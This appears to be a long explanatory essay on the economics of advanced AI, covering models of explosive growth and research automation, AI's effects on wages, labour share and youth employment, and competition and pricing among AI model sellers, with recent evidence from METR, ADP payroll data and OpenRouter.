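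The last column corresponds to the paper's best-known simulation, in which AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. Output becomes infinite, a "singularity", within six years. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress that are already very fast. The world's stock of AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year. Together, the two trends increase effective computing capacity roughly tenfold every year.

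The simulation's result is also sensitive to the return to software research, which supplies three quarters of the total in that column. If that return were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would fall to 0.93 and growth would not explode. Even with a return of 1, fully automating software research alone would put the economy exactly at the threshold. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy that only just passes the threshold may take many decades to reach the singularity. Consistent with this, Trammell and Korinek concluded in their survey that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own.

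### Experiments, approval and adoption

Davidson and colleagues combine human and AI tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, so AI keeps the same influence over output however abundant it becomes. With an elasticity of substitution below one, AI's influence would shrink as it got cheaper, much as information technology's share of income did. They call this decline "endogenous dampening" and consider it important to the economics of AI.

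Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, a co-author of the 2019 automation model described earlier, has worked out how strong the effect might be in science. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he treats the rate of progress as an average of what researchers achieve at many separate tasks. His earlier estimates with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of fields, suggest that in the typical field this is close to a harmonic average, which gives the weakest tasks the most weight (equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks).

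In a 2026 talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones gave the example that if AI became infinitely good at half the tasks in cancer research and nothing else changed, progress would only double. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because a laboratory would move its budget to the half that remained slow. The formula in his own paper includes this shift and implies that progress would quadruple.

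The paper assumes that about a third of research spending goes on equipment, materials and other things besides labour. The multiples below are for progress per dollar.

| What AI can do | Rate of progress, as a multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|
| Perform half of the non-labour tasks infinitely well | 1.44 |
| Perform all of the non-labour tasks infinitely well | 2.25 |
| Also take over 25% of human research tasks | 4 |
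| Also take over 50% of human research tasks | 9 |
| Also take over 90% of human research tasks | 225 |

If "transformative" means a tenfold acceleration, AI therefore has to take over roughly half of what human researchers do, however clever it is. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so Jones expects much smaller gains there. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold solved the famous problem of predicting the shapes of proteins, but a drug designer who knows a protein's shape still has many experiments to run.

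Jones's historical evidence is suggestive but hard to measure. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not obviously advanced ten times faster. One could reply that this software doesn't choose research questions or design studies, whereas AI might do both. In Jones's model, that would mean AI automates a larger share of tasks.

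Agrawal, McHale and Oettl also stress bottlenecks, but bottlenecks limit research less in their equation, which multiplies the productivity of four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. A tenfold improvement in one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive, even if the other three never improve. Their conclusions are still moderate, mainly because they assume human judgement will remain necessary for about ten years. They would call a rise in long-run growth from 2 to 4 percent transformational.

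Other delays are outside the laboratory's control. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes clinical studies that take years to recruit participants, mouse colonies that take months to breed, and ethics and safety boards that must approve the work. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that ideas will also continue to face barriers when people try to put them to use.

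Some of these obstacles delay growth, while others limit it. If approval always takes five years, a surge of new drugs arrives five years late but is just as large. If regulators can handle only a fixed number of applications, or hospitals can enrol only so many patients, extra ideas wait in a longer queue. Such limits weaken the case for explosive growth much more than delays do. AI might make each trial yield more by choosing better candidates for testing, but the limit would remain.

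Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In Jones's formula, when AI is extremely good at the tasks it does, effective research effort rises with the inverse square of the share of tasks left to people. Suppose AI takes over 1.7 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimated for past automation in private business. Effort then grows by about 3.5 percent a year, and at a return of one third, technology grows by just over 1 percent. If the rate is 10 percent, effort grows by 23 percent a year and technology by about 7 percent.

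So the reply is correct, but it depends on automation continuing. If AI took over three quarters of human research tasks and then stopped, research effort would be 36 times as high. At a return of one third, technology would eventually settle at a little over three times its old path, and growth would return to normal. For growth to explode in this setting, automation must keep accelerating or eventually reach every task that matters.

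### AI research in late 2026

AI companies are a natural place to look for the loop because much of their research is cognitive work. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

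According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace by about 70 percent.

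*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the basis for the 80 percent figure.

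Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The ideas production function leaves open whether it compounds. A jump in research effort raises growth at once, whatever the value of β. In the one-sector example, AI speeds up research on both sides of the threshold, and the difference appears over the next few doublings. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. This is some evidence for the explosive side, but one year of faster progress cannot establish it.

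The evidence from Anthropic concerns only software research, one link in Davidson and colleagues' network. It makes a high degree of automation there more plausible than it was a year ago. It is very weak evidence about how much of chip design, drug testing or ordinary production AI can take over, and there is no known rate for converting a benchmark index into GDP. If AI companies permanently doubled their pace of research while the other links stayed weak, better models would still add to output, but the tasks that need people would limit how much. Economy-wide acceleration would require the same change in hardware and other research, or enough extra output from AI to pay for a much larger stock of chips.

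## Labour economics: wages, income shares and job loss

Rapid growth could make workers much richer or poorer, because their pay depends on the demand for human work as well as on total output. Labour economists separate three quantities that people often confuse: the hourly wage, the labour share and employment, which is the amount of work that people do. By definition,

labour share = wage × hours worked / national income

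Suppose national income doubles while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 percent. If people work as many hours as before, the hourly wage rises by a third. If total hours fall by half because many people lose their jobs, the hourly wage rises to nearly 2.7 times its old level. Economists therefore can't reliably infer falling wages from a falling labour share, or safe jobs from a rising average wage.

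### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the task-based model to separate three effects of technology on labour demand. When machines take over tasks that people did, labour's share of income falls (the displacement effect). Automation also cuts costs and raises output, so firms demand more labour for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises the labour share (the reinstatement effect).

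Whether automation lowers the wage depends on how much money it saves. Suppose tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas function and automation reduces the share of tasks people do from 60 to 55 percent. The numbers of workers and machines stay the same for now.

| Cost of the machine before the change, relative to a worker | Output | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +15.6% | 60% → 55% | +5.9% |
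| 67% | +1.5% | 60% → 55% | −6.9% |

A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker displaces as much labour as a very cheap one, but only the very cheap machine raises output enough to make up for the displacement. Under these assumptions, automating one more task raises the wage only if the machine costs less than 19 percent of what the worker costs. Economists call automation that is barely cheaper than the worker "so-so", and as long as people keep many other tasks, it is worse for wages than automation by a very cheap machine.

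New tasks can reverse the loss. If they brought the labour share back to 60 percent without adding to output, the wage in the so-so case would end 1.5 percent above its starting point. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that displacement was stronger and reinstatement considerably weaker in the three decades before their study than in the preceding decades.

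This history is reassuring only if people have an advantage in the new tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before chatbots existed. An AI that could already do each of these tasks could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

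Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, take the argument about falling shares further. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. An economy with a lot of capital can have too high a labour share, because it is using people for work that its machines could do. In the simplest version,

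wage = A × λ × k^(1−λ)

where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour of work. A lower λ gives workers a smaller slice of a larger output, and the wage peaks at λ = 1/ln k.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share (from 60 to 59.4 percent, say) would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

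The theorem is more convincing than these numbers. The data measure k in dollars or euros of capital per hour. At $200 an hour, close to what the American estimate implies, the simple formula puts the best labour share at 19 percent. But if we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.2, its logarithm turns negative, and the formula implies that a higher labour share always raises the wage. The effect on wages can't depend on the choice of units, so applying the formula requires knowing how much capital it takes to replace an hour of work in the tasks next in line for automation, which is the cost comparison in the table above. Autor and Kausik also exclude market power, another cause of falling labour shares. If firms gain market power and pay workers less than they produce, the share and the wage fall together.

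### When investors can add machines

The wage fell in the so-so case partly because the number of machines stayed the same. Automation had raised the return on each machine by 14 percent, which would normally attract investment. If investors add machines until the return falls back to its old level, the number of machines grows by 27 percent and the wage ends 3.8 percent above its starting point instead of 6.9 percent below it.

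Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that this holds for a very wide range of technologies. Their argument has four premises:

1. Production has constant returns to scale.
2. Markets are competitive.
3. The interest rate stays constant, so capital expands for as long as machines earn more than they cost. Economists call this a perfectly elastic supply of capital.
4. The supply of labour does not grow with technology.

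With one kind of good and one kind of worker, the proof takes a few lines. Workers receive whatever capital does not:

total wages = output − (r + δ) × K

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and K is the capital stock. A better technology produces more output from the same inputs. Firms then change the amount of capital they use, but the last machine they add produces only what it costs, so a small adjustment leaves total wages unchanged. The whole gain from the technology goes to workers. This is true even of a technology that somebody designed to replace them.

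With many goods and many kinds of workers, the conclusion is weaker. The average wage still rises if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. This condition has held in past data, though a long chip shortage could break it for a while. Whether or not it holds, at least one group of workers must gain, but a majority could lose. If people can move freely between occupations, relative wages stay fixed and everyone gains. Otherwise, taxes on the workers who gain could compensate those who lose.

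Caselli and Manning describe cases in which the argument fails. New technology might increase firms' market power, or the gains might go to the owners of a scarce input, such as a rare earth that robots require. A higher interest rate would also take income from workers. If capital is worth two and a half years of output, each extra percentage point on the interest rate transfers 2.5 percent of output to the owners of capital, or about 4 percent of total wages at a labour share of 60 percent. Caselli and Manning see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate. They also note that robots identical to people would remove the limit on the supply of labour. Their method compares economies after they have settled down, so it cannot describe how such a world would come about.

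### Wages as automation nears completion

Korinek and Suh rank all human tasks by the amount of compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks every year. If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines can eventually do them all.

The table shows their model for an economy with ten machines per worker. One machine can replace one worker in any automated task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Output and the wage both start at 1.

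| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 75% | 5.6 | 5.5 | 98% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, automation raises wages for most of the process. As machines do more, people concentrate on the tasks that limit output, and the scarcity of their labour makes it valuable. The wage starts to fall once machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, and by 91 percent it has fallen by 85 percent. At that point there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, so some have to compete with machines, and this competition lowers everyone's wage to what a machine earns. Because the model predicts a long rise in wages before the fall, twenty years of rising wages would not be evidence against it.

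More machines postpone the fall. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, people would lose their scarcity only when machines could do 99 percent of tasks. The wage therefore depends on what Korinek and Suh call a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their main calibration, which uses an elasticity of 0.5, capital can grow by up to 18 percent a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain for people, there are three possible outcomes:

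| Fall in the share of human-only tasks each year | Long-run wage |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grows at twice that rate |
| 9% to 18% | Still grows, but more slowly the faster automation goes |
| Above 18% | Falls to what a machine earns and stays there |

These thresholds are well above the 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for past automation, but growth of 18 percent requires people to save 56 percent of output. With the values used earlier for the present economy, capital would grow by only 3 percent a year even if machines did nearly everything, and wages would collapse if the share of tasks that only humans can do fell faster than that. The response of saving to high returns therefore matters as much to workers here as the speed of AI progress.

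In Korinek and Suh's model, wages eventually collapse if machines come to do every task, however much people save. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In both scenarios, wages end 64 percent below their starting level, while output goes on to grow by 18 percent a year. In another simulation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

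Several extensions of the model change the outlook for wages. If a scarce natural resource receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even at the present pace of automation, because the resource limits how much capital the economy can use. Wages would keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. Faster technical progress would also raise wages, since it increases the earnings of machines and of the workers who compete with them. To bring the wage back to its starting level, technology would have to become 2.8 times as productive, which would take 35 years at 3 percent a year and 11 years at 10 percent.

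### The cost of replacing a worker with compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where wages settle in the long run. Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will grow without limit. The model also has constant returns and competitive markets, and its only scarce inputs are compute and human skill.

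Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Output cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless that work becomes infinitely valuable. Energy, food, logistics and science are likely examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

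The argument then runs as follows. If people alone did some bottleneck task, their fixed number would hold back an economy whose compute kept growing. The value of that task would rise until it paid to use compute for it, so machines eventually do all bottleneck work. People may still do some of it alongside them. But an extra worker is now worth only the compute that he or she saves, and output becomes a sum:

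output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all workers)

where A is what a unit of compute earns. (Supplementary work that machines leave to people adds a further, limited amount.) The wage cannot exceed A times the compute that it would take to replace the worker at the most demanding task he or she can do. Supplementary workers earn less than this ceiling, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too. As compute grows and the ceiling stays put, the labour share approaches zero.

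Economists often reply to fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that two countries both gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. Restrepo accepts that people will have something to sell. But when one trading partner becomes vastly larger, it ends up making the smaller partner's goods as well as its own, and its costs set the price of whatever the smaller partner sells.

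Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If replacing a worker takes that much computing, and a chip performing 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour, the ceiling on wages is between $20 and $2,000 an hour.

| Compute needed to replace a worker (operations per second) | Chips | Ceiling on the hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10 | $20 |
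| 10^17 | 100 | $200 |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $2,000 |

The surveyor from the first example, who earns $30 an hour, would take a pay cut at the low estimate but would be unaffected by the ceiling at the high one. Cheaper chips or better algorithms would lower all three figures. AI already does some office tasks with much less computing than a brain uses, but the ceiling depends on the hardest task a worker can do, which may be physical. Nobody knows the long-run value of A either, and today's rental price is not a measure of it. The calculation mainly shows that the theory is compatible with both poverty wages and very high ones.

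The estimates of computing power give a rough idea of when labour's share might become low. At the low estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second. Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at 10^21, based on an estimate from early 2023. If that capacity doubled every seven months, as AI computing has done recently, it would match all human brains after about ten years at the low estimate and 13 at the high one. Labour's share could then be at most half, and it would shrink quickly afterwards. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that compute can keep growing this fast. The annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013, and they expect AI chips to meet the same physical limits.

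Restrepo's most hopeful result is that total wages will be higher than they were before AI. Workers could always form a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so their total wages cannot fall below that. This result is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, because Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's table, too, the final wage is the same as the wage before any automation. The collapse takes away all the gains workers made while automation was partial.

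Thompson and colleagues object to Restrepo that full automation might be better for workers than no automation and still leave them worse off than they are today. Korinek and Suh's calibration shows why workers would get little protection from a separate zone without automation. At the start, a worker has 4.6 units of capital and produces 2.1 units of output. After full automation, renting the same capital would cost 2.3 units, because its owners can earn more elsewhere. Since the rent would exceed the worker's output, a group of workers could rebuild the old economy only if they owned its machines.

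### The premise that divides them

Caselli and Manning rule out a fall in the average wage under their conditions, while Korinek and Suh derive a wage collapse. Both results hold within their own models, which differ in how the return on capital behaves. In Caselli and Manning's argument, investment brings the return back to its old level. This happens only while machines need people, because the economy cannot produce more people. Once machines can do everything, no amount of investment lowers the return. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, the return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 percent a year to 40 percent and stays there. Caselli and Manning saw no clear cause for such a rise in the interest rate.

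Theorists disagree about whether some essential work will always need people. If it does, and capital keeps up with automation, wages can rise indefinitely. If machines can do all essential work, the cost of a machine that does the same work limits the wage. Neither an elastic supply of capital nor a falling labour share is enough on its own to determine what happens to wages.

Restrepo's case that no such work exists rests partly on engineering and partly on a guess about what people want. A patient who prefers a human therapist to an equally good machine might still accept a machine that had the skill of a whole team of the world's best therapists and was available at any hour. This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport, where, as Thompson and colleagues note, spectators pay partly to see human struggle. Work that people prefer humans to do would support wages generally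 only if it took a large and lasting share of spending and enough people could do it.

Evidence from past technology doesn't settle whether AI will raise or lower wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents a model in which better AI raises wages unless AI and labour are much closer substitutes than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come mostly from machines that could do only part of what people do, so they are a reasonable guide to the next few steps of automation but a poor guide to the final steps, when machines could do all of it.

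An average can also hide large differences between workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups. As AI improves, the wages of people it can replace, such as customer service agents and translators, fall in absolute terms. The wages of doctors and teachers, whom the model treats as irreplaceable, rise in line with GDP. Wages rise even more for the engineers who build AI, because other firms have to compete with AI companies to hire them. If AI could also do the engineers' and doctors' work, their wages would fall too.

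### Losing a job and finding another

The long-run models assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants to work has a job. In practice, it takes time for workers to find jobs and for firms to find workers. Search-and-matching theory, for which Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics, explains unemployment by these delays. In its simplest form,

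unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who lose their jobs each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. If s is 1.5 percent and f is 30 percent, unemployment settles at 4.8 percent. If AI raises s to 2.5 percent, unemployment rises to 7.7 percent. If it also reduces f to 20 percent, unemployment reaches 11 percent.

After a sudden shock, the number of people who remain unemployed depends heavily on how quickly they find work. Suppose AI eliminates a million jobs at once. If 30 percent of the displaced workers who are still unemployed find a job each month, about 14,000 are still looking after a year, compared with about 540,000 if 5 percent do.

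Firms create a vacancy when they expect the new employee to earn them more than the cost of recruiting and training. AI that makes employees more productive therefore encourages hiring. But hiring can fall even before AI can do a job, because a firm that expects AI to take over the job in two years may not want to spend a year training someone for it.

A new job may also pay much less. Many skills are valuable in only one occupation, so a claims adjuster who becomes a shop assistant loses the part of their wage that came from knowing about insurance. Caselli and Manning's result that all workers gain assumes that workers can move freely between occupations. This may be realistic over a generation, as young people choose different careers, but it is less realistic for a 55-year-old who loses their job.

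How abruptly workers' skills lose value depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if compute is scarce, firms automate a task gradually, and workers move to other tasks while total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful and firms lack only a better algorithm, they automate a task as soon as the algorithm exists, and wages may jump up or down. Once AI can do every task a group of workers can do, the group's wage drops immediately to the cost of compute. Until then, those workers may earn unusually high pay, which could encourage others to train for the job shortly before its pay falls.

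*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) tries to measure how well workers would cope with losing their jobs to AI. Manning and Aguirre built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 percent of the American workforce. According to Brookings, a think tank, the index combines workers' savings, their age, the density of the local labour market and how easily their skills transfer to other jobs. They then compared each occupation's score with its exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks AI could affect.

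| Group | Workers |
|---|---|
| In the quarter of workers most exposed to AI | 37.1 million |
| Of these, in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity | 26.5 million |
| Highly exposed and with low adaptive capacity | 6.1 million |

About 71 percent of the most exposed workers are in relatively well-prepared occupations. The 6.1 million vulnerable workers make up 4.2 percent of the workforce and are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Manning and Aguirre stress that exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs.

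The index is most useful if AI displaces people a few occupations at a time. A software developer with savings in a large city has good prospects when only software firms are cutting staff. If banks, law firms and consultancies cut staff in the same year, transferable skills and a dense local labour market will help much less, because the jobs that use those skills are disappearing too. "Above median" is also a ranking, so it would stay the same if everyone's prospects got worse.

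### Young workers in 2026

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow millions of workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

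The 19 percent gap is relative to employment in less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had grown by 10 percent, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by 11 percent. If it had grown by 23 percent, employment in the exposed jobs would be about the same as before. The gap could also overstate the loss of work, because young people who would have become programmers may have taken less exposed jobs instead, which raises employment in the comparison group.

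Several details suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. In their November 2025 version, the gap was 16 percent after controlling for shocks that affect a whole firm, and the result did not depend on technology companies. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Firms adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, and pay changed little.

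SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that employment of older workers in occupations exposed to AI has held steady or grown, and that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. This pattern fits search theory better than a model in which wages adjust at once. A firm that needs less labour can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, which mostly hurts people who don't yet have a job. Experienced staff also know things about the firm and its customers that an AI system may lack.

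We cannot use this evidence to tell which long-run model is right, because it is consistent with all of them. Caselli and Manning expect some groups to lose while the average worker gains. In Korinek and Suh's model, people displaced from one task can suffer long before the general wage peaks. In Restrepo's, workers suffer temporary losses as AI takes over particular tasks. The empirical studies also compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they cannot detect a change that raises or lowers everyone's wages together.

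If Caselli and Manning's conditions continue to hold, the return on capital should fall back after each wave of investment, and the average wage should keep rising. A lasting rise in that return, together with falling pay in occupations that had previously gained from automation, would be much better evidence that labour was becoming less scarce than the data discussed above.

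## Industrial organisation: who sells AI and at what price

Caselli and Manning's argument that workers receive the gains from better machines assumes that competition keeps the price of machines close to their cost. Industrial organisation, which studies how firms compete and set prices, drops that assumption. The price of an AI can be much higher than the cost of running it, and that price determines how much of the saving goes to the seller, the firms that use the AI and their customers.

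### Three prices for the same task

Suppose firms need a million identical tasks a year. A person does each task for 100, and an AI does it using compute that costs 5. If only one company sells the AI, it can charge 99 per task, because the buyers' only alternative costs 100.

Now suppose two sellers offer different products. Each buyer's favourite is as good as a person, and the other product is worth less to that buyer by an amount between 0 and 20, with buyers spread evenly over that range. Each seller then earns most by charging 25, its cost of 5 plus 20. If anyone can enter the market with an identical product, competition pushes the price down to cost.

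| Market | Price | Buyer's gain per task | Seller's gain per task | Rise in other workers' real wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 99 | 1 | 94 | 0.1% |
| Two differentiated sellers | 25 | 75 | 20 | 8.1% |
| Free entry | 5 | 95 | 0 | 10.5% |

The last column assumes that these tasks make up 10 percent of the cost of living, that buyers pass all of their savings on to customers, and that other workers' pay stays the same.

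The workers who used to do the task lose that work in all three markets. If they find other work at 80 instead of 100, lower prices limit their loss of purchasing power to about 12 percent with free entry and 14 percent with two sellers. A single seller would also have to lower its price, because the displaced workers would now do the task for 80. At a price of 79, buyers gain 21 per task, 20 of it from the fall in wages, and the displaced workers still lose 18 percent of their purchasing power.

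A standard formula links a seller's margin to its customers' alternatives. As Lehr and Restrepo (2025) explain, a profit-maximising firm sets

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1/ε

where marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit and ε is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. In the two-seller market the margin is 80 percent, so ε is 1.25. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number that reflects a company's social aims. A company that wants to widen access would use a lower number, and one that wants to slow the disruption of jobs might use a higher one.

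The margins in the table must also cover the cost of training the model. With two sellers, each earns 10 million a year before training costs. If training costs each of them 8 million a year, both survive, but at 15 million only one can. With free entry, no seller can recover the cost of training, so that case describes companies that run a model somebody else has trained and given away.

### Concentration and entry

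Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find large economies of scale and scope in foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. Training costs the same whether a model serves a thousand customers or a billion, and a company that has trained a model to write software can sell much of the same ability to lawyers. Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip towards one company, for example because a better model attracts more users, whose feedback helps to improve it further.

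Their other main concern is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study, describes growing incentives for AI companies to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) add that Nvidia dominates advanced chips and that a few incumbents control phone operating systems and office software. Competition between AI sellers does little for buyers if another stage is a monopoly. In the example, if a lone chipmaker raised the cost of compute from 5 to 60, the free-entry price would also rise to 60.

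Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment-research firm, reports that Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, and has a contract to supply it with at least $121 billion of hosting. Anthropic also competes with some of its customers. When it launched a legal product, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI. Such retaliation limits an integrated company's power only while customers have another good supplier.

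The best evidence of entry comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, who studied use of language models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. During 2025 the number of companies with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of hosts, which run models for customers, rose from 27 to 90. Most of the newcomers worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At least ten competing hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available of these models. But the number of companies making closed models stayed at ten from April onwards, so entry was much easier at the cheaper end of the market.

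Leadership also changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is roughly equivalent to going from two equal competitors to five.

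Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one. The turnover among the leading models suggests that many firms still switch when something better appears, so this concentration may not be a sign of loyalty. The OpenRouter data probably overstate how easy switching is, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies. A bank that has spent a year approving one supplier would find it harder to leave.

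### Falling prices and steady bills

The price of GPT-4's 2023 level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet the average price customers paid per token, the small unit of text by which sellers charge, barely changed during 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. Du similarly finds that prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while those of flagship models followed no steady trend. A firm that keeps buying the best model may therefore see little of the price decline on its bill, though it gets much better models for its money.

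Open models cost almost 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Since closed models keep many customers despite their higher prices, either the index misses important differences in quality, or buyers will pay a lot for privacy, support and a trusted brand.

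*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that customers use closed models for high-value work and open models for large volumes of cheaper work. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts a similar division. In its model, a seller facing a cheap open rival does best by lowering prices for customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave, and still charging high prices to those who value quality most.

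Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut raises a model's use at a particular host by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run, so cutting prices hardly increases revenue. This estimate does not belong in the margin formula, because it leaves out customers who need more time to switch. With ε at 1.1, a seller would charge eleven times its marginal cost, and customers who could not leave immediately would leave within a few months.

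### AI companies' accounts in 2026

Anthropic's stock-market filing provides unusually detailed figures for one AI seller. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up 47 percent from the previous quarter, and an operating loss of $567 million. The company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 5 percent of the earlier quarter's revenue.

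These figures are far below the 95 percent margin of the single seller in the example. They do not rule out market power, because a company can charge customers far more than it costs to serve them and spend the difference on training its next model. Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the quarter, or 58 percent of revenue, which includes more than the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's prices also vary widely by model. A million tokens of output cost $10 from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1.

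Much of the money in AI goes to the owners of computing capacity. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. For now, owning scarce computing capacity seems to put a company in a stronger position in this market than having a leading model.

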